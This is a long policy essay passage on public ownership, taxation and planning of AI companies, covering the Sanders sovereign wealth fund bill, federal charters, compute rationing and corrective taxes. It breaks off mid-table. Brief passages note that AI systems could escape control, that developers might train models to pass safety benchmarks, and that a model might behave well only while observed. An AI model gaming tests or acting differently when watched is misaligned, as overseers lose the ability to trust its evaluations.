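Senator Bernie Sanders adopted their framework, at a much higher rate, in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the US Senate in June 2026. The bill would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. Its definition of AI includes large data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay.

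The tax applies in full as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A company with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of the company. A growing company would therefore have a very strong reason to keep its AI receipts just below the threshold. It could not do this by splitting in two, because the bill treats companies under common control as one.

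A company that also does other things would have 90 days to separate its AI business, and the tax would then apply only to that business. The separated company could not share directors with a company outside AI, lend to one or enter a joint venture with one, and no entity engaged in another business could hold it. Read literally, that last rule would force Google and Broadcom to give up the shares they bought when Anthropic went public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Google's shares at about $10 billion and Broadcom's at about $1 billion. Ninety days is also very little time to divide a company like Google, where the same engineers and data centres serve both search and AI.

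The bill includes rules against some kinds of avoidance. A company that reincorporated abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. Large customers would have to report what they spent on AI, which would expose a supplier that under-reported its sales. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough to bring the government's stake to 60%.

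Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and President Trump could veto it.

### What it would cost the other shareholders

The bill would make each company issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. If the original shares were worth $10 each, the company would be worth $1,000 both before and after, because issuing shares for free adds nothing to what it owns. Each of the 200 shares would then be worth $5. An investor with ten shares would keep all ten, but their total value would fall from $100 to $50.

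To give the government a fraction f of its equity, a company with N shares must issue N × f/(1 − f) new ones. A 5% stake requires about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones, and each existing share loses 5% of its value.

Whenever a company later issued more shares, including to its employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number for free. This would make raising money much more expensive. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half owned by the Treasury and half by private owners, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury holds $55 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, down from $50 billion, and the $5 billion they lost has gone to the Treasury. According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its stock-market listing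 in November and a private sale of shares alongside it. On that amount, the same rule would have cost its private owners about $58 billion, on top of the original tax. A company could borrow instead, but lenders charge high interest to companies that lose money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that an equity tax would reduce investment. They think AI is lucrative enough to withstand it, though they admit that any forecast is speculative. They also argue that shareholders in successful technology companies can best afford to pay. These arguments are more convincing for a small stake than for half. A tax would not undo past investments in OpenAI, but someone deciding whether to fund a new developer would expect to lose half the value of any success above the threshold, and would need prospects roughly twice as good to make the same investment.

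### A tax or a taking

The US Constitution lets Congress tax people without compensating them, but it requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes for public use. If the courts ruled that the equity tax was a taking, the Treasury would have to pay market value for the shares, and the policy would raise no money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments have long accepted taxes in forms other than money. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* gives the example of a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on. The Court regarded the shells as ordinary articles of commerce. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares makes existing shares less valuable but doesn't confiscate them.

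Proponents of a tax paid in shares say the biggest obstacle is uncertainty over whether shares are fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as another. Courts have tended to treat a demand for fungible things, such as money or oyster shells, as a tax and a demand for one specific thing as a taking. Shares, unlike money or oyster shells, carry votes. Investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has tested the point, and shares in an unlisted company such as OpenAI are harder to exchange.

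Opponents could also call the levy a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. That would be close to impossible for a tax on companies concentrated in California. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would label their proposed tax an excise, as the Sanders bill does, but they concede that its economic effect looks more like that of a property tax. They consider the scope of the rule on direct taxes uncertain.

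A court might well distinguish their modest stake from the bill's 50%, which would come with a compulsory break-up and override each company's charter. The bill treats every company above the threshold equally, which should help it against a takings claim, since a taking usually singles out particular owners.

### The commission and its votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The President would appoint its seven members, four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Five seats would be for people with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, and the President could dismiss them only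 for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes the lists as bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but under the bill, the minority party's leaders would not draw up any of them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms. The commissioners' five-year terms would protect them less, because a president who served eight years could replace them all.

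The bill would give the Treasury half the votes along with half the shares, even in a company whose founders hold special shares with extra votes, because the company would have to issue each class of shares in proportion. Suppose the founders hold 10 shares with ten votes each and other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founders have 100 of the 190 votes, so they always win. Under the bill, the Treasury would receive 10 special shares and 90 ordinary ones, which would give it 190 of 380 votes and reduce the founders' share of the votes from 53% to 26%.

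The commission would hold exactly half the votes, one short of a majority. If every other shareholder opposed it, the vote would be tied, which would block a merger but not elect a director. In practice many small shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually win. It would have to place as many directors on each board as its votes allowed. Those directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and no one could sue them for putting these aims ahead of profit.

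Reason objects that a company acting against its own financial interests will not stay profitable, and the fund will then fail. That overstates the problem, because solvency is one of the five aims and a company can cancel a product without going bankrupt. But the commission would reduce its own income each time it restrained a profitable activity, so the state would gain a financial interest in the growth of AI.

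The bill also bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies so as to coordinate how they compete. Suppose the commission wanted OpenAI and Anthropic both to hold back a new kind of model for six months for safety reasons. Voting for the delay at both companies might break this rule, and if it voted for the delay at only one, that company would lose customers to the other. A delay for the whole industry would probably still need a regulation.

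The smaller stake that Bearer-Friend and Polcz have in mind would give the government less power. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can ask questions, propose resolutions and try to persuade others, but it loses whenever the rest disagree. Avi-Yonah therefore thinks the government needs a golden share, a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The United States has had one in U.S. Steel since 2025. A golden share would barely dilute other shareholders, but it would raise no money. Avi-Yonah suggests that even a golden share may not be enough, and that the government may have to treat AI companies as public utilities.

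### Whether $1,000 a person is realistic

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which Columbia Gorge News calculates is about $1,045 a person. Reason's headline wrongly describes the payment as monthly.

The tax itself might make the fund worth less, because investors would pay less for companies whose directors may put other aims ahead of profit and whose future share sales carry a 50% surcharge. Nobody knows how much less, but if the fund were worth half as much, the payment would also halve. The table gives both cases, as well as a fund that held only half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI, at values of $1.5 trillion and $1.25 trillion. The fund would own half of each company and private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share,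 so the companies would have to pay out twice what the fund needed.

| | Value of fund | 5% a year | Per person | Total dividends needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,045 | $700 billion |
| Half that value | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $522 | $350 billion |
| Anthropic and OpenAI only | $1.4 trillion | $69 billion | $205 | $138 billion |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue is running at roughly $120 billion a year, so they could not pay dividends of $138 billion even if they had no costs. Most of the $7 trillion, and nearly all the cash in the early years, would have to come from the companies that sell chips and computing.

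Mollenkamp reports that Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. She also reports that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill provides only that no payout shall require a sale. The bill authorises Congress to spend the 5% but does not require it to, so the cheques would depend on a vote every year.

Avi-Yonah argues that without dividends the government would have to sell shares, and would eventually have none left. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a fund this large could regularly sell some shares without losing influence, or borrow against them. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The money might last, since the remaining shares could grow in value faster than the fund sold them, but the fund would eventually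 lose control of the companies. Borrowing would let it keep its votes but would add interest payments.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies fell in value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payment would receive less. Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings.

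### Smaller stakes and voluntary promises

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper in April 2026, two months before the Sanders bill. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in a range of assets across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Spreading its investments this way would make the fund less vulnerable if one developer failed, but would also give it much less say over any one of them. Tech Policy Press criticises the mechanisms as vague, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

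By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the latest valuation, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Paying out 5% of its value each year would come to about $3 billion, or $9 per American. In June, Trump had told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would then become a partner.

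In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) call the voluntary approach a mistake. They expect private negotiations to produce shares without votes, or a contract that a later administration could quietly cancel. They also suspect that the companies would want something in return, such as weaker regulation. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) similarly suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. The public may learn little about such a deal. For example, the terms of Canada's $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Toronto developer, are undisclosed, so Canadians cannot tell what votes or dividends they have bought.

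Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, in a public benefit fund if its shareholders agreed. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has not yet named. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that, with earlier pledges, about a fifth of the shares would go to public purposes. But the government would get no votes, because the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and promised one share in his company SpaceX to every child in America (The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026)). Giving shares to so many people would spread the gains, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that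 millions of small shareholders have little influence over a company.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed an older idea, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. A developer would sign a contract to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1% of the world's economic output, the developer would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion in profit in a year, far more than any company ever has. The promise is easy to obtain because signing early costs almost nothing, but collecting on it could be much harder because by then the developer would be rich enough to fight the contract for years.

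The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, received about 26% of the company when it reorganised in October 2025, a stake worth some $130 billion at the time. The same percentage would now be worth $325 billion, although the foundation's percentage has probably fallen because OpenAI has since sold new shares. The foundation has the right to appoint the company's directors, so it controls OpenAI with far less than half of the shares. It answers to its own board and not to voters, but a government with a small stake could ask for the same right.

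### Cronyism

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, told Reason that the Sanders bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". The worry is that a government that owns part of a company will do it favours, such as buying its products, regulating it leniently or hindering its competitors.

The United States is already testing this on a large scale. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies since Trump returned to office, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel, where the government committed up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10%. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake rose to $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, which still leaves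 taxpayers with a large unrealized gain. But the deal began when Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign and then suggested that the company give the government a 10% stake. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says that the government should be a neutral referee but now has a stake in the teams, and that Congress did not approve the investments.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that a tax passed by Congress would apply to every large AI company on the same terms, which leaves less room for private bargains. The Sanders bill would also require the commission to publish its votes every quarter and bar its members from working for an AI company for five years after leaving. These are advantages over the Intel deal, but they don't fully protect companies outside the fund. If the government owned half of every large developer, it would have little reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic,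 but it might favour both over a small newcomer or a free model that anyone could download.

The bill's rules on conflicts of interest also cover only the commissioners and their families, who could not own shares in the companies the commissioners oversaw. The President who appointed the commissioners and the congressional leaders who drew up the lists could still own such shares. Trump, who personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, told an interviewer in November that he would have "loved" the government to take a stake in the company but worried about the law on insider trading.

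## Planning systems that decide what AI companies build

A government with half the votes in a developer can block some decisions, but the managers still propose what to build and the other shareholders still expect a return. A planning system gives a public body some or all of the power to decide what the company builds. Some planning systems take much more of that power from the company than others.

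Suppose a developer has 100,000 advanced chips free for six months. Medical researchers want to use them to search for new antibiotics and can pay $2 an hour for each chip. Training a more capable general model is worth $3 an hour per chip to the developer. Without intervention, it will train the model, because renting to the researchers would cost it about $440 million. A public body might choose the antibiotics, the model or neither. Being able to choose neither matters a great deal for safety, because a planner that always has to build something can redirect AI development but may be unable to slow it.

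### A public competitor

In the mildest form, the public sector only competes with private companies for customers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, propose an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run their own models and private companies have to match them to win business. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They prefer this to state shareholding because they too fear cronyism. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and say that dependence on those companies has held the Norwegian government back from acting on climate change.

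Sanders and Schneier's example of a public option is Apertus, an AI model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built with appropriately licensed data on public supercomputers. They praise its transparency but concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks. Part of the gap is due to scale, since the largest version released in 2025 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ in total. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill and roughly a third of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

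A hospital that cares about privacy might still choose Apertus, and the hospital's private suppliers might then improve their terms. A customer who wants the most capable model has no reason to switch. In the example, the public agency would decide only how to use its own chips, based on what its scientists and users told it, and would answer to the ministers who funded it. It could decline both projects, but the private developer would still train its general model. If the agency tried to catch up with the leaders, it would add one more developer to the race.

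### A federal charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, wants to require every AI company to get a federal charter before doing business in the United States. According to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the charter would combine the constant supervision that national banks receive with the testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. It would add to existing federal and state laws without replacing them.

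Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Congress would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve the rest. Charters would need renewal after ten years. Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. A company that refused the terms could lose its charter, which Common Dreams likens to a corporate death penalty. Federal inspectors could also order an emergency shutdown.

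The authority would therefore know what its tests and the sworn statements revealed. It could refuse to release the general model, but the published terms give it no power to order a search for antibiotics. The tests may also come too late. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal says the charter would ban companies from deploying models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. Government testers would see such a model only after a developer had trained it, and a system that can escape control may be dangerous before anyone sells it.

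The charter would also forbid companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, so Google would have to separate its data centres from Gemini. Separation might keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the developers that depend on them, but it wouldn't change what the highest bidder wanted to build. In the example, a company with no model of its own would own the chips and rent them to whoever paid $3 an hour, so they would still be used for the general model.

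The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and leaves much undecided. Broadband Breakfast notes that the proposal doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a hospital that adapts a model for its own use would need a charter. The billion-dollar threshold is under a thousandth of Anthropic's value, so Congress could have to vote on many fairly small companies. Democrats disagree among themselves about chartering, and National Law Review warns that the veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule could stop many AI bills.

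### Control of prices and access

Avi-Yonah's suggestion that governments may have to treat AI companies as public utilities would give a commission power over prices. American regulators have traditionally let an electricity company collect

allowed revenue = running costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested).

A developer with running costs of $40 billion, $100 billion invested and an allowed return of 10% could collect $50 billion a year. The commission would calculate this figure from the company's accounts. It could also require the company to serve every customer at the published price, so that it could not turn away a hospital. A company that disagreed could go to court, and American courts require a fair return for investors.

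This formula can encourage construction. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that if the allowed return exceeds what investors would accept, a regulated company gains by adding capital it doesn't need. If investors would accept 8% and the commission allowed 10%, every extra $10 billion of data centres would earn shareholders $200 million a year more than they required. Utility regulation could then make AI cheaper for customers while speeding up data centre construction.

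A commission can restrain this by reviewing new projects, as many American states do before a utility builds a power station. It could refuse to let the developer recover the cost of training the general model from its customers. But it would normally ask whether customers needed the new capacity, and many of them want better models. It would need a separate mandate and different experts to reject a model that was useful but dangerous.

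### Prizes and public allocation of compute

Some public bodies steer research without giving orders. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) describes prizes for particular innovations. The public would choose the goal, AI companies would recover their investment from the prize, and anyone could use the resulting models for free. In the paper's example, a prize of more than $440 million for a new antibiotic would make medicine the more profitable choice for a developer that could be sure of winning, though the developer could still ignore it. Free access carries a risk, because a system for designing medicines can also be used to design poisons, as the 2022 chemical weapons experiment showed.

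A government can also hand out computing time. The US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource in 2024, in which academics submit proposals for time on computers that public agencies and companies provide. This takes none of a developer's own chips, so the antibiotic researchers would get their computing time and the developer would still train its model.

Rationing would take far more control away from developers. During the Second World War the United States allocated steel, copper and aluminium among producers, and a government could do the same with advanced chips. The developer would have to apply for permission to use its 100,000 chips for a general model. The allocation office could refuse both the general model and the medical project, so it could slow development more directly than a charter authority that reviews only finished models. A company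 that disagreed could appeal, or rent chips in a country without rationing.

The office would know where the chips were but would have trouble finding out how laboratories were using them. A laboratory that received chips for medicine could use some of them to train a general model, unless inspectors could distinguish the two kinds of work. The office would also answer to a government with its own priorities, just as wartime rationing offices answered to governments that wanted more weapons.

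### Elected investment boards

Aaron Benanav of Cornell University would replace private investment altogether. He intends his design for the whole economy and calls it a framework for institutions, not a detailed plan. *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (Benanav, 2025) describes its money and records, and *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (Benanav, 2025) explains its method for choosing what to build.

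1. People receive credits, which they can spend only on consumption. Firms trade with one another in points, which they cannot save, reinvest or convert into credits. A successful AI company could therefore neither make its founders rich nor pay for its own next model.
2. Society sets aside a fixed share of its resources for investment, perhaps 20%, and divides it among about twenty boards, each responsible for a sector such as healthcare or energy.
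3. Firms submit proposals that give the cost in points and the benefits in kind, such as cleaner air or better jobs. Technical reviewers identify proposals that cost more and deliver less than an alternative.
4. The board's members vote. Workers, users and communities in the sector elect them, and technical experts may have seats too. The board funds the most popular proposals until its budget runs out. The rules must also allow vetoes of projects that undermine values people care about, and run-offs between incompatible ones.
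5. An open ledger called the Data Matrix records anonymised spending and connects it to ecological and social effects, so that anyone can look up or forecast the consequences of an investment.

Suppose a board with 100 million points received these proposals:

| Proposal | Cost in points | Antibiotic candidates tested | Office hours saved each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 60 million | 40 | 0 |
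| General model A | 80 million | 10 | 5 million |
| General model B | 90 million | 8 | 4 million |

The reviewers could reject model B, because model A costs less and does more of everything. They could not rank medical research against model A without deciding how many office hours a drug candidate is worth. The board doesn't have enough points to fund both, so it has to vote. It could also veto the model and spend the points on something unrelated to AI. No investor would lose money. The firm could not turn to a venture capitalist, so it could only revise its proposal or campaign for different board members. A column for the chance of catastrophe would be much harder to fill in, and board members might disagree about whether it should outweigh all the others.

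The division into sectors complicates this choice. Benanav lists separate boards for healthcare, for communication and information, and for defence. The two projects might never compete before the same board, because an earlier decision on dividing the money would have determined how much each sector could build. If the information board vetoed a general model as too dangerous, the defence board might still fund one. Benanav would create committees for goals that cross sectors, such as decarbonisation, and AI would presumably need a similar one.

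Much of the use of AI would also need no approval from the boards. In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav says a school could use its ordinary budget to try existing AI tools, but would need a board's approval for a new system across its whole district. Such a system might take 20 to 30 million points from an education budget of 100 million. A board could therefore stop an expensive training run but would not review harmful uses of an existing model.

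Nobody has tried the full system. Benanav (2026) argues in *Beyond capitalism* that a sequence of reforms could establish it without changing the whole economy at once. But until the reforms cut off private investment, a developer could still raise money elsewhere if a board refused to fund it.

### Whether AI is finished equipment

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, argues in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* that planners like Benanav treat technology as neutral equipment that a better government can use for better goals. A language model already reflects its makers' choices. They trained it on cheaply copied text, charged for it by usage and made it talk like a companion, which encourages people to get attached to it. A board that later required it to be fair and save energy would be adjusting a product that other people had designed.

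Morozov's deeper objection is that people's values change as they use AI. They are working out what chatbots should mean for teaching or friendship by living with the technology. A board cannot simply collect the public's values and apply them to AI, because AI is helping to form those values. Morozov would instead fund many experiments. A city could run models trained on local documents under rules its residents set, and artists and archivists could build others for endangered languages.

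Benanav answers that someone would still have to decide which experiments received large amounts of computing and electricity. Small trials need no board, and a board that chooses between projects doesn't have to agree on a list of values first. Members can support the same project for different reasons and change their minds when they see the results. That is a good answer to the charge that boards would fix society's values in advance, and Morozov's many experiments do need a way to divide scarce chips. It is less convincing on the design of AI, because the firm has usually made most of the design choices by the time a large proposal reaches the board, and members may be able to do little more than approve or reject it.

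Neither of them designed a system for preventing catastrophe. Both rely on learning from experience, which works when a school can drop a bad teaching tool but works badly if the first serious failure is irreversible. Morozov's approach would also create more developers to inspect, although small local models need far less computing and are probably less dangerous than the largest ones.

### Nationalisation and democratic control

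Under nationalisation the state owns the developer and appoints its managers. It can see the company's records and question its engineers, so it knows more than an outside inspector. If the managers refuse an order to search for antibiotics, the state can replace them, although it may struggle to replace engineers who leave. It can also close the general-model project and sell the chips. Ownership also allows the state to pursue neither project.

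Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership if the state isn't democratically controlled. Some socialists share this worry. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* argues that nationalisation alone would deepen the worst harms of AI under the current American administration, and that even elected officials should not govern the technology on the public's behalf. It proposes giving decisions about AI to the people whose lives it changes, in proportion to how deeply it affects them.

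Supporters of public ownership can reply that the present arrangement isn't democratic either, since voters cannot remove the few executives and investors who make the decisions. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership strongest when private companies grow powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions. That argument justifies some public control, but not necessarily control by the president. Benanav's boards come closer to what the Jacobin article asks for, because workers and users would elect members to make investment decisions.

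Catastrophic risk makes it harder to decide who should have a vote, because an AI system that escaped control in California could harm people in Kenya. Cecilia Rikap, whom Jacobin cites, objects to American nationalisation because people around the world supplied the data for these models, and she calls for international democratic control. The danger to people in other countries is at least as strong a reason for international control as the data they supplied, since an elected American board might weigh the danger to Americans carefully and still give too little weight to everyone else.

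### What planners can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the information that matters in an economy is local and short-lived, such as which machines are idle this week, and no central office can collect it all in time. Prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it without needing to know why.

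The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose the antibiotic researchers found a better method after two months and needed only 40,000 of their 100,000 chips. If they were paying $2 an hour per chip, they would have good reason to give up the rest. If an allocation office had given them the chips for free, they might keep all of them in case they received fewer next time.

Benanav accepts much of this, and so keeps markets between firms. A bakery should be able to replace a late flour supplier without asking a board. The boards decide only on larger investments, and firms that know their own work make the proposals. The Data Matrix helps less, because Hayek's point was that this kind of knowledge is hard to turn into statistics. The boards would also lose the test that profit provides. A firm that promised large social benefits would risk none of its owners' money, so board members would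 have to check afterwards whether the benefits had appeared.

Hayek's argument is weaker for knowledge about catastrophe. A planner can infer from the $3 price what the developer expects to earn from the general model, but the price includes almost nothing for the danger to people who neither buy nor sell the model. A market can therefore direct the chips to a dangerous use even when everyone responds sensibly to prices. A planner still has to learn about the danger, and the engineers who trained a model usually know it best. They have a reason to keep quiet if they expect the planner to cancel their project when they report a problem.

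### When planning slows development and when it speeds it up

A planning body can slow dangerous development if it has authority over every large training run, including military ones, can act before training begins, and doesn't depend on building more AI for its income or reputation. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence with some of these powers. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until the department had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Companies would then need authorisation to develop advanced models as well as to release them (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The department could forbid a general model while still allowing AI work on antibiotics.

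A state plan can also speed up AI development. Furendal cites the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as signs that public research could cover the enormous cost of training AI. The state wanted all three finished quickly and paid for them without waiting for customers. A government that saw general AI as a weapon, or as a race against China, could give the developer another million chips and not require it to make a profit.

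Even a democratic plan without military aims might remove a limit that markets place on AI development. Private spending on AI would probably fall sharply if investors lost faith in it. Benanav wants public investment to run at full capacity every year to end recessions. If his boards favoured AI, they could keep building it when private investors would have stopped.

Governments can also delay AI without any settled plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme, and ARI (2026) says the administration prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The same administration opposes binding safety rules. Officials who don't have to explain their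 decisions can block one model and allow the next, and delaying a release doesn't stop the developer from training a successor.

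## Whether a tax makes an AI developer more careful

A government can tax AI companies for the danger they create and still leave them free to decide what they build. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed corrective taxes in 1920, and Faivre and Cen (2026) apply his idea to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They count catastrophic risk among the costs developers impose on others, because developers keep the gains from advanced models while everyone shares the danger.

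### A tax equal to the expected harm

Suppose a training run is worth $2 billion to its developer and carries a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm to other people. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the harm, or $10 billion. If the developer had to pay that much before starting, the run would lose $8 billion, so the developer would cancel it.

Now suppose the developer could spend $500 million on precautions that cut the chance tenfold, to 0.01%. The expected harm and the tax would both fall to $1 billion, and the run could go ahead. The table shows the developer's profit under this tax, under a flat tax of $1 billion on every run, and under no tax.

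| | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Flat tax | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Corrective tax | −$8 billion | $0.5 billion |

Under the corrective tax, spending $500 million on precautions saves the developer $9 billion. The government doesn't have to specify which precautions to take, because the developer has a financial incentive to find the cheapest ones that work. The flat tax lowers profit by the same amount with or without precautions, so the developer still earns more by skipping them.

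A higher flat tax could even favour careless developers. At $1.7 billion, a developer that insisted on precautions would lose $200 million and give up, while one that took none would still earn $300 million.

### Measuring the chance of a disaster

The example assumes that someone knows the chance is 0.1%. If officials believed it was 0.01%, they would charge $1 billion, and the developer would pay, take no precautions and keep $1 billion. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of such events "inherently speculative". The $10 trillion figure for the harm is no more certain, and it is hard to say what dollar amount to put on human extinction. A carbon tax is much easier to set, because officials can calculate emissions from the fuel a company burns.

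One way around the problem is to base the tax on safety tests. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for developers whose models do well on public benchmarks. Suppose Congress taxed AI revenue at 3%, but at only 1% if a developer's models passed. At Anthropic's late-October revenue, passing would save the company about $1.6 billion a year. It would have a strong reason to make its models safer, but just as much reason to train them for the test. Faivre and Cen accept that companies might pass a test without making their models much less dangerous. A developer could also do this without meaning to cheat, if its model behaves well only while people observe it.

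The tax could instead depend on precautions an inspector can see, such as outside testing or guards at the data centre. Officials would then have to decide which precautions matter, as they would under a regulation, and the developer would lose its reason to look for better ones.

Most of the taxes that legislators have proposed don't depend on how dangerous an AI system is or what precautions its developer takes. Faivre and Cen suggest using excess-profit taxes to reach the companies behind the largest models, but concede that these taxes don't put a price on particular harms. A token tax doesn't apply to training at all.

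A compute tax does apply to training. If larger models are more dangerous, it might make people safer by making such models rarer. But developers can also respond by using each chip more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to do this, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the usual cost. They welcome the result because it saves energy. The result also suggests that a compute tax could reduce computing without reducing what the models can do or the harm they could cause.

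### How dearer compute affects spending on safety

Developers use compute to make their systems safe as well as capable, so a compute tax makes both more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

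safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system gets more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety. θ could be negative if customers would buy only safe systems, as they might with self-driving cars.

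Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one. The developers compete for a prize, and one with twice the performance of its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. A disaster destroys the prize and causes every developer a further loss. Each developer therefore uses some of its chips for safety out of self-interest, although it could have used them to improve its chance of winning.

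For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a tax leads it to use only a quarter as much compute for each purpose. Its performance halves. With less compute for safety, its safety would also halve if the system were equally hard to control, but a weaker system may be easier to control. The result depends on θ:

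| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | New chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
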